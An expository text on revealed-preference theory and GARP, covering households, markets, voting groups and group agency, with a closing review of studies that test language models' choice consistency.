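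Each of these bundles would have cost $13 in the week when the couple bought the other, so the couple violates GARP, with an efficiency index of 0.65. Yet Nina and Omar each acted sensibly in both weeks, spending all their money on the fruit they like. The division of money between them changed, and a record of the couple's total purchases leaves that out.

Now suppose Nina and Omar each have $10 in both weeks, at the same prices as before, and both like both fruits. Nina buys (4, 2) and then (2, 4), which violates GARP. Omar buys (0, 10) when oranges are cheap and (10, 0) when apples are. Together they buy (4, 12) and then (12, 4). Each combined purchase costs $20 and would have cost $28 in the other week, so the couple satisfies GARP. Omar's large shift towards the cheaper fruit outweighs Nina's smaller shift towards the more expensive one.

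With only two purchases, the total can be consistent only if at least one member is. If Nina and Omar had both violated GARP, each would have spent enough every week to afford their own bundle from the other week. The couple could then have afforded its total from the other week too, so it would also have violated GARP. With more purchases, the total can be consistent even if no member is, because different members can violate GARP on different pairs of budgets. That is how Becker's random consumers form a consistent group, and why the averaged worms could pass without any one worm being consistent.

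### When a market behaves like one consumer

Economists often model all the consumers in a country as a single *representative consumer* who maximizes one utility function. In 1953, W. M. Gorman worked out when this is legitimate regardless of how income is distributed. Moving a dollar from one person to another must leave total purchases unchanged, so at any given prices, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way. Graphs of each person's purchases against income are then straight, parallel lines, though some may be higher than others.

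Suppose that in a couple, Nina always buys 2 apples first, Omar always buys 2 oranges first, and each splits the rest of their money equally between the two fruits. One week apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and Nina has $18 and Omar $2. She buys 5.5 apples and 7 oranges, and he buys 2 oranges. If they had $10 each, she would buy 3.5 apples and 3 oranges and he would buy 2 apples and 6 oranges, so their total would still be 5.5 apples and 9 oranges. The next week the prices are swapped, and so are the incomes. The couple buys 9 apples and 5.5 oranges, which would have cost $23.50 the week before, when they had only $20. Their purchases therefore satisfy GARP even though income shifted from Nina to Omar. Together they buy what one person with their combined income would buy by taking 2 apples and 2 oranges first and then splitting the remaining money equally.

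Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, mentions that the same result also holds when people have different tastes, provided that each divides spending in proportions that don't depend on income and that each person's share of total income never changes. Nina the apple-lover and Omar the orange-lover would meet this condition with $10 each every week. Together they would buy exactly what the vending-machine shopper would have bought with their $20. Kirman thinks few economists would find either set of assumptions plausible. Richer people do not spend an extra dollar on the same things as poorer people, and price changes make some people richer and others poorer.

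More recently, Jackson and Yariv showed in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a representative can have the same kind of preferences as the people represented, such as an attitude to risk that fits the same formula as theirs, only under restrictions that are also strong. Everyone's utility function must be linear in what the person receives.

Without such restrictions, almost no properties of individual demand carry over to the market. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved this in the early 1970s for an economy in which people start with some goods and trade them. The market's *excess demand* for a good is the amount people want minus the amount they already have. Kirman explains that three properties do carry over from individual demand: it changes without jumps as prices change, only relative prices matter, and the total value of what people want to buy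 equals the value of what they want to sell. Debreu showed that any pattern with these three properties is the combined excess demand of some set of textbook maximizers, at all prices above a minimum that can be as small as we like.

A market made up entirely of maximizers can therefore violate even the weak axiom, for the same reason as in the case of Nina and Omar. When the price of apples rises, people who own apples become richer and the rest become poorer, so the price change also shifts spending between people with different tastes. A market's failure to satisfy GARP is therefore not evidence that anyone in it is inconsistent.

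### A consumer nobody agrees with

A market that satisfies the axioms can also mislead. Kirman objects that the representative consumer may prefer one situation to another when every person represented prefers the reverse. He credits the first numerical example to Michael Jerison in 1984. A simpler example needs only three purchases. Suppose Nina ranks bundles of a apples and b oranges by a⁴b, and Omar ranks them by ab⁴. Nina then always spends 80% of her money on apples, and Omar always spends 80% of his on oranges.

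| Situation | Prices (apple, orange) | Nina's money and purchase | Omar's money and purchase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | $100: (80, 20) | $100: (20, 80) | (100, 100) |
| B | (1, 2) | $120: (96, 12) | $175: (35, 70) | (131, 82) |
| C | (1, 2) | $50: (40, 5) | $245: (49, 98) | (89, 103) |

An economist who sees only the prices and total bundles finds no violation of GARP. In situation A, the total bundle from C would have cost $192 out of a budget of $200, so A is strictly revealed preferred to C. Situations B and C have the same prices and the same total spending of $295, so their bundles are tied. At those prices, the total bundle from A would have cost $300, which exceeded the budget. Therefore, every utility function that fits the total bundles, and in which more is better, ranks A above B.

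Nina and Omar both prefer B to A. Her score is 24% higher in B than in A, and his is nearly 3% higher. The economist wrongly treats B and C as equally good for the couple, although moving from B to C transfers $70 from Nina to Omar. A government that used the representative consumer to choose between A and B would pick A, which both citizens like less.

Kirman also objects that a policy often changes who has the money, so a representative consumer whose choices matched total purchases before the policy may not match them afterwards. If the data reject a model with one consumer, either the theory of choice or the assumption of a single chooser may be wrong. Varian's aggregate US data didn't reject the model, but even a demanding test would not have shown whether the utility function that fitted Americans' total purchases ranked any options as Americans did.

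### Households that bargain

Economists used to treat a household as one consumer, which they call the *unitary model*. In 1988 Pierre-André Chiappori proposed the *collective model*, in which each member has their own stable preferences and the members reach an *efficient* agreement. This means that no other use of the money would make one of them better off without making another worse off. For a couple, the household's purchases maximize

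U₁ + μU₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the partners' utilities and μ measures the second partner's bargaining power. If μ never changes, the best value of this sum that a bundle allows is itself a utility function for the household, and the household satisfies GARP. If μ rises when the second partner earns more, the household can violate GARP although neither partner's tastes have changed. Nina the apple-lover and Omar the orange-lover are an efficient couple of this kind.

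Demuynck and Hjertstrand set out the model's equivalent of Afriat's theorem. Purchases fit the model if and only if they can be divided between the partners so that each partner's own record satisfies GARP. Food and clothing can be split directly. Both partners enjoy all of a shared good such as heating, so the test splits its price instead. Each partner's share of the price represents what a little more heating is worth to that partner, and the two shares must add up to the market price.

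Researchers rarely know what each member of a household consumed, so Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, derived conditions that use only prices and household totals. The conditions also allow partners to care about each other's consumption. If a household bought x when it could have afforded y, they require only that at least one partner prefers x to y. The test looks for a way to assign each such preference to one partner, the other or both without contradiction. An assignment fails, for instance, if both partners prefer x to y but the household bought y when x was cheaper. In the apple-lover's household, Nina prefers (9, 2) to (2, 9) and Omar prefers the reverse, so there is no contradiction.

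A household can fail this test only if the data cover at least three goods and three purchases, so any record of just apples and oranges passes. The test would be harder to pass if each member's budget were known. Suppose each partner in the couple that bought (9, 2) and then (2, 9) had spent $10 each week and cared only about their own fruit. Any $10 share of either bundle would have cost at most $8 in the other week, so both partners would have violated GARP however they divided the fruit.

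Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, applied the collective test to a Russian survey that recorded purchases of 21 kinds of goods in eight rounds between 1994 and 2003. Their sample was 108 employed people living alone and 148 couples without children at home in which both partners had jobs. All the single people satisfied GARP, but 31 of the couples (21%) violated it. All the couples passed the collective test.

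All 108 single people passed GARP, which is informative even though the test was easy. A random chooser facing the couples' budgets would pass about 87% of the time. If the single people's budgets were about as demanding, the chance that 108 random choosers would all pass is less than one in a million. The couples failed more often than random choosers would have, which fits the idea that each couple was two people with stable tastes whose influence over the budget varied.

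To see how much each partner's control over the spending had to vary, the researchers assumed that the smaller share was the same size in every round, but that the partner who controlled it could change between rounds.

| Split of spending between the partners | Couples failing, out of 148 | Random households failing |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 (the same as GARP) | 31 | 12.6% |
| 49/51 | 16 | 10.2% |
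| 47/53 | 5 | 5.9% |
| 45/55 | 1 | 4.1% |
| 40/60 | 0 | 2.2% |
| 0/100 | 0 | 0.05% |

Small shifts could explain nearly every violation. But the more the split can vary, the weaker the evidence a pass provides. In the last row, one partner or the other makes all the decisions in each round, so a couple passes if its eight purchases can be sorted into two consistent lists. Nearly all sets of random purchases can be sorted this way. One person whose tastes changed back and forth would also pass. The main reason to attribute the violations to bargaining rather than changing tastes is that the single people showed no sign of changing tastes.

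Cherchye and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which control could shift only where a couple's record would otherwise violate GARP. At a 30/70 split, 3 couples (2%) failed, compared with 11.6% of random households. This is better evidence for the collective model, though the test somewhat favors the model because the researchers used each couple's own violations to decide where to allow a shift.

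### Pairs in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can ask who will consume what. In *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights* (2011), Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock had 102 students come with a friend or romantic partner. Each student divided €10 among wine, orange juice and M&Ms at nine different sets of prices, and each pair did the same together. Half the pairs did the joint task first. The pairs also recorded how they would share each product.

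Ninety-two percent of the individuals and 90% of the 51 pairs satisfied GARP. The researchers simulated random choosers by mixing the participants' actual choices, and these failed 82% of the time for both individuals and pairs. The pairs were therefore about as consistent as the people in them. The pairs made all nine choices in one sitting, so the balance of power within each pair had less time to change than it did in the Russian couples.

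Only 43 of the 51 pairs had recorded shares that satisfied GARP for both members, even with bargaining power free to vary, while the joint purchases of 46 pairs satisfied it. So in at least three pairs, the joint purchases were consistent but at least one member's share was not, as when Omar's swings hid Nina's. Most of the violations were small, and 50 of the 51 pairs passed the test of the shares when the researchers allowed for errors of 2.5% of spending.

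Larger groups can be more consistent than individuals when their members talk to each other. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) found that groups chose stochastically dominated gambles less often than individuals did. Discussion always made choices more rational, whereas combining votes without discussion did so only sometimes. Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, studied choices between earlier and later payments. They found that individuals were impatient and inconsistent over time, but that groups whose members could first tell each other how they meant to vote were patient and highly consistent.

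Neither experiment tested GARP. Cai (2025), in *Collective Rationality*, has registered one that will, with 25 budgets and groups of three and five. It will compare the groups' efficiency indices with those of their members. The registry lists no results yet.

### Groups that vote

Voting can produce inconsistent choices even when each voter is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered this in the eighteenth century. Suppose Nina, Omar and their housemate Priya vote on dinner.

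| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | curry | pasta | soup |
| Omar | pasta | soup | curry |
| Priya | soup | curry | pasta |

Three housemates are voting on dinner. Curry beats pasta by two votes to one, pasta beats soup, and soup beats curry. Each housemate ranks the three dishes, but the household has no ranking of them. If they vote on two dishes and then put the winner up against the third, the third always wins. Someone who saw soup win this way might conclude that the household likes soup best, when soup won only because it came up last.

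Cycles like this are uncommon in small groups. If three voters each rank three dishes at random, the majority's choices form a cycle one time in 18, compared with one time in four for a single person who chooses between each pair of dishes by tossing a coin. Passing the test on a few pairs of options is therefore weak evidence that a committee has any common view.

Cycles also disappear when the options lie on a line. If the housemates are voting on how much to spend on a party, and each likes an amount less the further it is from their own ideal, the majority's choices are transitive, and the group's favourite amount is the middle voter's favourite.

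### When a group has preferences of its own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it wants things to be, and the capacity to act on its surroundings when the two don't match. These states must also be reasonably rational, which includes being consistent with one another. A group can meet these conditions if its members organize themselves so that the group forms judgments and goals and acts on them.

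Simple voting often isn't enough to give a group consistent attitudes. Suppose the housemates agree to buy a van if they can afford one and need one. Nina thinks both are true. Omar thinks they can afford it but don't need it, and Priya thinks they need it but can't afford it. Majorities think that they can afford the van and that they need it, but a majority is against buying it. To be consistent, the household has to overrule one of these majorities. If it lets the votes on money and need decide, it will buy a van that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitude to a question need not be a summary of its members' attitudes to that question, though it still depends on their attitudes taken together.

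Others deny that groups have wants of their own. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held in 1975 that to say a group wants something is to say that all or most of its members do. The economist James Buchanan had argued in 1954 that voting cycles are not a defect, because a group is not a being that could be rational or irrational. Cherchye and colleagues cite a similar view, that individuals have preferences and households don't, as one reason for interest in the collective model. Someone who holds this view can accept the van example, since the household's decision still follows from what three people think and the rule they adopted.

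On this view, a pass shows only that the members' tastes, incomes and way of settling disagreements together produced a stable pattern. It gives no reason to attribute the ranking that fits the totals to anyone, and that ranking may be one that nobody holds, as the example that put A above B shows. Nor does a failure show that the members lack preferences, since the household that bought (9, 2) and then (2, 9) contained two people with clear preferences.

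Passing a revealed-preference test counts for more on List and Pettit's account, because consistency is one requirement for agency, but only if the group's own organization produced that consistency. A market that meets Gorman's condition passes any test of GARP, so it has preferences on the behavioural account. But the shoppers may never have met, and nobody in the market represents total demand or would act to correct it. A committee that discusses a joint budget is a better candidate for having preferences, and Guala and Hausman both allow that committees can have them in the dispositional sense.

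List and Pettit describe one procedure in which a group takes a provisional vote on each question, checks the result against its earlier decisions, and reconsiders if they conflict. Aguiar and Kashaev's generator also avoids contradicting its record, but a committee can ask which decision was mistaken and, if it was the earlier one, change it. A group's response to being shown its own inconsistency is therefore better evidence of agency than a consistent record.

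Members can also reason from the group's point of view. In the matching game that Rubinstein and Salant describe, both players do best if both pick the first action, but each has reason to pick it only if the other will. A player who asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" can see that both should pick it. Theorists call this *team reasoning*, and *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose 2008) reports two experiments as evidence that people do it. If they do, a group preference can exist as a shared ranking in its members' minds, even in a group with no formal procedures.

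A couple who pool their money and ask what they want as a couple could make the same purchases as a couple who divide their money and shop separately, and both could satisfy GARP. Moving income from one partner to the other, while keeping their total income and prices the same, might distinguish the two couples. The first couple's total purchases should stay the same, while the second couple's should change unless both partners spend an extra dollar in the same way.

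## Language models on revealed-preference tests

A language model can take the same test thousands of times and start each run with no memory of the last. Researchers can also reword a question while changing nothing else, which is hard to do in experiments on worms. Models are therefore convenient to test, but if one passes, it is harder than with an animal to say whose preferences the result is evidence of.

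### Budget tests

In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a test that was hard to pass by chance. When simulated choosers picked at random from the same budgets, 99.9% violated GARP. The model's average efficiency index, which is 1 for choices that satisfy GARP, was at least 0.997 in each of the four kinds of choice. The 347 Americans the researchers recruited had averages from 0.963 to 0.985 on the original version of the problems.

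The researchers then presented the same kinds of problem in two other ways. In the original version, the model read how many units of each good one point would buy. In another, it read how many points one unit cost. In a third, it had to pick one of 11 bundles from each budget line. The table shows the average efficiency indices.

| Kind of choice | People, original version | Model, original version | Model, cost per unit | Model, list of 11 bundles |
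|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Payment now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing with a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People's scores also fell in some of these conditions, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the format is unfamiliar, the model may fall back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". This habit alone can't explain the violations, because a chooser that always divides its points equally, or always buys equal amounts of both goods, satisfies GARP. The model must have followed a habit on only some budgets, or made arithmetic mistakes.

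The near-perfect scores on the original version may also have a simple explanation. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions much like the one fitted to the worms, with a weight for one good and an exponent for how easily one good replaces the other. For the model, the weight was between 0.50 and 0.51 and the exponent between 0.47 and 0.52 in all four kinds of choice. A chooser with a weight and an exponent of exactly one half maximizes √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of the two goods. It can do this without knowing what the goods are, by dividing its points in proportion to what a point buys. If a point buys two units of one good and one of the other, two thirds of the points go to the first.

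The estimates for people differed much more from one kind of choice to another, with weights from 0.51 to 0.74 and exponents from 0.33 to 0.98. People gave their own payment nearly three times the weight of a stranger's, while the model weighted the two almost equally, as it did meat and tomatoes. A chooser's attitudes to risk, delay, strangers and meat are unlikely to all have the same shape. The estimates are averages, so they don't prove that the model followed the proportional rule, but they suggest that it was responding mainly to the numbers in the question.

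Newer models are less sensitive to changes of format. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The large models averaged at least 0.994 in both tasks, even when they had to choose from a list of 21 options or received all 25 problems in one message instead of one at a time. The small models averaged from 0.953 to 0.994 in the basic version, but the single message reduced Qwen's score on risk from 0.980 to 0.739 and Llama's score on sharing from 0.968 to 0.756. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test with costs per unit, which had caused GPT-3.5-Turbo's largest fall.

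In the basic version, each new question came with the conversation so far, so the models could see their earlier choices. A model could therefore have passed by avoiding choices that contradicted earlier ones, as the generator of random but consistent purchases does. Putting each question in a separate conversation would rule this out.

### Moral questions and gambles

Budget tests can also use opinions instead of goods. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 5, with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model answered 160 times, each time with a different limit on its answers. In one round, for example, each step of agreement might use 2 points for the first statement and 1 point for each of the others, with a limit of 12 points. Some rounds reversed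 the scale for some statements, so that each step towards disagreement used points instead. The model chose from 100 sets of answers drawn at random from those that used all the points.

No model satisfied GARP exactly, but a maximizer might have failed too, because its favourite set of answers was often missing from the list. Seror therefore compared each model's efficiency index with the indices of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of the random choosers. Chance alone would produce about two such models, so some of the seven probably had a stable pattern. They included versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but also Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models.

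The pattern may not reflect much of a moral outlook. The seven models' estimated ideal answers were all between 2.2 and 3.1, close to the middle of the scale. A model that always chose the most neutral set of answers would score well. Seror also warns that coherent answers may be mimicry of how people talk about morality.

Several models chose "Option 1" in every limited round. Models' comments on their own choices also gave little evidence of preferences. In one round, Mistral Medium wrote that its choice was random because it had no personal preferences. In another, it wrote that its answer assumed the user had moral values and preferences similar to its own. The mental account of preference relies partly on verbal reports, but these two contradict each other.

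Other researchers have tested models on choices between gambles, where consistency requires more than a ranking. The *expected-utility axioms*, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s, include transitivity and a condition called *independence*. If someone prefers a holiday to a bicycle, independence requires them to prefer a coin toss between the holiday and a book to a coin toss between the bicycle and the book. Andrews, Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms in language models, but many fewer when the models reasoned more before answering.

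Transitivity alone is an easier test. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, collected 60,000 choices between pairs of gambles from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Violations were rare and occurred only in versions that Meta had trained further to hold conversations. The other versions may have passed only because of how the answers were combined. The researchers asked every question in both orders and added up the answers, so a language model that always took the first gamble would appear to choose each one half the time. Such answers perfectly fit one of the two statistical models they tested, in which a chooser draws a ranking at random for each choice, because a chooser whose rankings are all equally likely also picks each gamble half the time.

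### Twelve models choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separated the effect of an option's position from the effect of its contents. In June 2026, they asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For seven models with published weights, they could directly read the scores that determine how likely a model is to write "A" or "B". For the other five, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude, they estimated the probability of each letter from repeated answers.

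The researchers tested six axioms of choice, but not GARP, since the investments had no prices. Every model chose the investment with the higher return and lower risk whenever one option had both. Choices among three investments were almost always transitive. The other tests in the table measure whether a model treats two identical investments alike, and whether its relative liking for two investments stays the same when the researchers add a third that is worse than both. A score of 1 is perfect in each column.

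| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Added worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

When the two investments were identical, most models nearly always picked the same letter. This is harmless for identical investments, but when two options are nearly equal, their order on the page may decide the choice. The scores in the last column measure how much adding the worse option changed the odds of choosing one investment over the other. A score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three, and 0.12 means a factor of about 15. Even after a 15-fold change, a model may still nearly always pick the same investment, as when the odds fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 67 to 1.

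The high scores for transitivity also depend on a correction for the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and averaged the results. The consistent ranking therefore belongs to an average over two prompts, just as the worms' ranking belonged to an average over worms. A user who asks once gets an answer affected by the order, and the answers to three such questions could form a cycle if the investments were close in value.

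The failures are still weak evidence that the models lack preferences. The order in which investments were listed affected how strongly the models favoured one more than it affected which one they favoured. Treating "investment X, listed first" and "investment X, listed second" as different options would remove the remaining contradictions, but John Broome's limit on redescription rules this out, since there is no good reason to care about the order.

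The models also differed in their attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster fitted the formula

score = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. The estimates of β were positive for all twelve models and ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one investment returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. By the formula, a chooser takes the riskier one if β is below 6/908, or about 0.0066. Qwen would take it and Ministral would not, so a user who asked a model to invest on their behalf could get different portfolios from the two companies' models.

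### Do coherent values emerge with scale?

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued that language models develop coherent values as they become larger and more capable. They asked models which of two states of the world they preferred, using many pairs drawn from 510 statements about subjects such as politics, money and animal life. Larger models answered more consistently, and a utility function fitted their answers better. Andrews summarizes the study as finding that larger models largely satisfied the expected-utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals.

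Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function can fit a fixed list of answers without showing how the model would answer new questions. Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test for this pattern, they took 100 of the statements and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For a statement about a new generator, a weaker version might describe one that often breaks down, and a stronger version one that never does. They compared all seven versions, including the original, with the same 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times and reversing the order of the options in half of them.

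Each pair of an improving statement and a fixed one gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the first statement improves. The table shows the share of curves that never fell. Models with reasoning switched on wrote out their thinking before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
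| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than both the smaller and larger GPT-5.4 models, with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 scored with it. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, especially the smallest, but made GLM-4.5 worse.

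When Ajayi and colleagues had the models compare two versions of a statement directly, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time on average. The reversals appeared only when the models compared each version with something else. For instance, a model might pick the fifth version over the fourth, yet choose the fourth over some other statement more often than it chooses the fifth over that same statement.

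The test is strict, because a single extra loss in 20 trials is enough for a curve to fail. For example, a curve that drops from 100% to 95% fails even though the model still nearly always prefers the statement. The curves generally rose, and on average the closest curve that never falls accounted for 93% of the variation in the win rates. Many of the failures may therefore have been small reversals in an otherwise orderly pattern, like the violations of a shopper with a high efficiency index.

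A model can also pass by being insensitive to changes in the options. One that always answered "A" would choose each option in half the trials at every step, because the researchers swapped the order, so all of its curves would be flat and none would fail. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had the flattest average curves. With reasoning on, its choices showed a statistically significant trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any model. It may have had preferences too strong for small improvements to change, which would be coherent. Opus had also written the statements, which may have given it an advantage.

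These results weaken the claim that coherence emerges with scale, but they don't refute it. Most of the evidence about size comes from one family of three models. Ajayi and colleagues point out that companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, so the small models may inherit the larger ones' abilities. The two studies also measured different things. A larger model may give more consistent answers about a fixed list of statements and still have no ranking that extends reliably to new statements.

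Ajayi and colleagues also found that the models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom and most coherent about life and species. They suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, a model's incoherence would be more like disagreement among many people than one person's confusion. But religion had only one set of statements and personal freedom had three, so the pattern may reflect how those statements were worded.

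### Model, persona or prompt

If a language model reproduces many people's views, it is harder to say who is choosing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that revealed preference theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while tests of language models treat a prompt as the budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle. Choices that pass such a test might be those of the model in general, of a character it is playing, or of the model only when given one particular prompt.

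Even the first GPT test gave the model a character to play. Chen and colleagues told it that it was "a human decision maker" and asked for the solutions it liked most. Its consistency and estimated preferences changed little when they instead told it to be a young child, an elderly person or a college graduate, although the real people in their experiment did differ by demographic group.

Evidence conflicts on whether other characters affect compliance with GARP. Andrews reports that in a 2025 study by Wen, assigning models roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" substantially reduced their compliance. Wang and colleagues gave their four models 14 characters, including several occupations, and none significantly changed any model's efficiency index. But in games about sharing money and taking risks, the characters changed the models' choices in 36% of the comparisons.

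A model that plays several consistent characters can therefore look inconsistent if researchers pool its choices, as the couple who took turns shopping did. Andrews recommends assigning one role to each batch of questions and testing consistency within it, since it isn't clear that a model should choose alike in different roles. This avoids counting a change of role as a contradiction, but a pass then supports a claim only about the model in that role, since a model could choose consistently in a role without having that role's preferences, as an actor can play a miser without being miserly.

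Changing the test conditions can help show whether a pattern of choices belongs to the model itself or only to one conversation or kind of prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 100 runs gave much the same estimates, so its pattern did not belong to a single conversation. But the pattern did not persist when prices were stated differently, so it belonged to the model together with one kind of prompt. GPT-4o remained consistent across characters and formats, which is better evidence for a regularity in the model itself. However, its choices in the games varied with the character, so they give less reason to attribute any particular attitude to sharing or risk to the model.

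On the behavioural account, a model and its prompt can count as a chooser if together they produce the right pattern of choices. The dispositional account also requires the model to have a standing tendency that the prompt reveals rather than creates. People also choose differently at work and at home, but we can usually explain the difference by what they believe about each situation and what they care about in both. There is little comparable evidence so far about what stays the same when a model changes roles.

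### Rules, textbooks and unlimited questions

Language models can pass budget tests in ways that a shopper probably wouldn't. Their training text likely includes explanations of GARP and many exercises in maximizing utility. A model that recognized the test could choose a textbook utility function and calculate the best bundle each time, much as the economists in Harbaugh and colleagues' study chose only chips or only juice to avoid embarrassing violations. The model would really be maximizing that function, but the function would reflect the goal of being consistent or simply the model's training on exercises, not an interest in the goods.

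None of the experiments shows that a model did this. GPT-3.5-Turbo's failures when prices were given as costs per unit suggest that it could not apply such knowledge reliably. A stable taste, the proportional rule or better arithmetic could each explain GPT-4o's results equally well. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could hide the test in an ordinary request, such as planning a week's meals at local prices. They could also keep the numbers the same and change the goods. A model that cares about the goods should divide its money differently between bread and gravel than between bread and cheese.

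Researchers can quickly ask a model thousands of questions, so it is easy to design a test that random choosers would fail, even with many goods. But more questions wouldn't expose a model that used the proportional rule without mistakes, and more questions of one kind don't show how a model would answer questions of another kind. Gauthier and colleagues' formula for how many purchases are enough assumes that choices change only gradually as prices and income change. A model's choices might change gradually with the numbers, but they can jump when only the wording changes, and testing more budgets in the original wording wouldn't reveal that.

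Asking more questions also makes failure more likely. Each new choice can add contradictions but can't remove any, so the efficiency index can only stay the same or fall. Any chooser that makes occasional mistakes will violate GARP if the test is long enough. This is one reason not to compare Seror's scores, which come from 160 choices, with scores from 25 choices. On very long tests, the size and pattern of a model's violations will be more informative than whether it passes.

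### Training a model to pass

In *Revealed Rationality* (revised August 2026), Andrews proposes using the axioms in training as well as testing. A computer would generate choice problems, the model would answer them, and the training process would penalize contradictions.

For budget problems, the penalty is one minus the efficiency index, so it shrinks as a model gets closer to passing. Andrews notes a flaw in the index, which can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP. Suppose a chooser in the fruit example buys (4, 2) for $10 at prices (2, 1), when (3, 4) would have cost the same, and then buys (3, 4) for $11 at prices (1, 2), when (4, 2) would have cost $8. These choices violate GARP, but shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the first comparison, so the index is 1 and the penalty is zero. Andrews proves that such exact ties have probability zero if the computer draws prices at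 random from a continuous range and each choice depends only on its own prices and income.

Andrews also recommends describing the same problem in several ways and counting contradictions between the answers. A second model could search for problems that expose inconsistencies. These steps would address the weaknesses that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-Turbo. Andrews proposes similar penalties for probability judgments and for choices under uncertainty. But he says developers would still need other ways to influence what a coherent model pursues, because its objective "could be arbitrary".

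One could argue that if a developer trains a model this way, passing a demanding test is no longer evidence that the model has preferences. A pass normally counts in favour of a ranking because a chooser without one would probably fail, but training against violations would teach a model to pass whether or not it had a ranking beforehand. The easiest rule to learn might also be the vending-machine shopper's, which incurs no penalty in any context or wording. The penalty would therefore not push the model toward a more discriminating ranking.

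The opposing argument is that the origin of a preference doesn't matter. People acquire tastes through upbringing and habit, and the rhesus monkeys may have formed part of their ranking of juices during months of practice. Few people would deny that a wine taster has preferences just because a teacher trained them to be consistent. On the dispositional account, training that gives a model a stable tendency to choose some things over others gives it a preference. On the behavioural account, passing a revealed-preference test counts equally whether or not the model was trained to pass it.

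An experiment by Buchanan and Foster supports this second argument up to a point. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose investments according to their formula, once with β set to 0.0001, which means almost no concern about risk, and once with β set to 0.0045. On pairs of investments not seen in training, the estimated values of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both models also became nearly indifferent to which of two identical investments came first. The training produced a regularity that extended to new cases without any instruction in the prompt to follow it.

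They specified the ranking in advance, though, while Andrews's penalty would not. The new pairs also used the same kinds of numbers in the same sort of question, so the result doesn't show whether the models had become cautious about money or had learned a formula to apply to two numbers. Someone who is cautious about money would change their choice on learning that the stated risk of an investment was out of date. They would also be cautious when a question described the risk in words, or when the choice was between two jobs.

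If the trained models behaved like this without further training, it would be reasonable to say that training had given them a preference. If they kept applying the formula to the printed numbers, training would have made them consistent in the way that the vending-machine shopper is. A model trained on the axioms may still have preferences, but passing a test with similar questions is almost no evidence that it does. Researchers would need to test cases that the training did not cover and check whether the model's choices respond to what it learns about the options.
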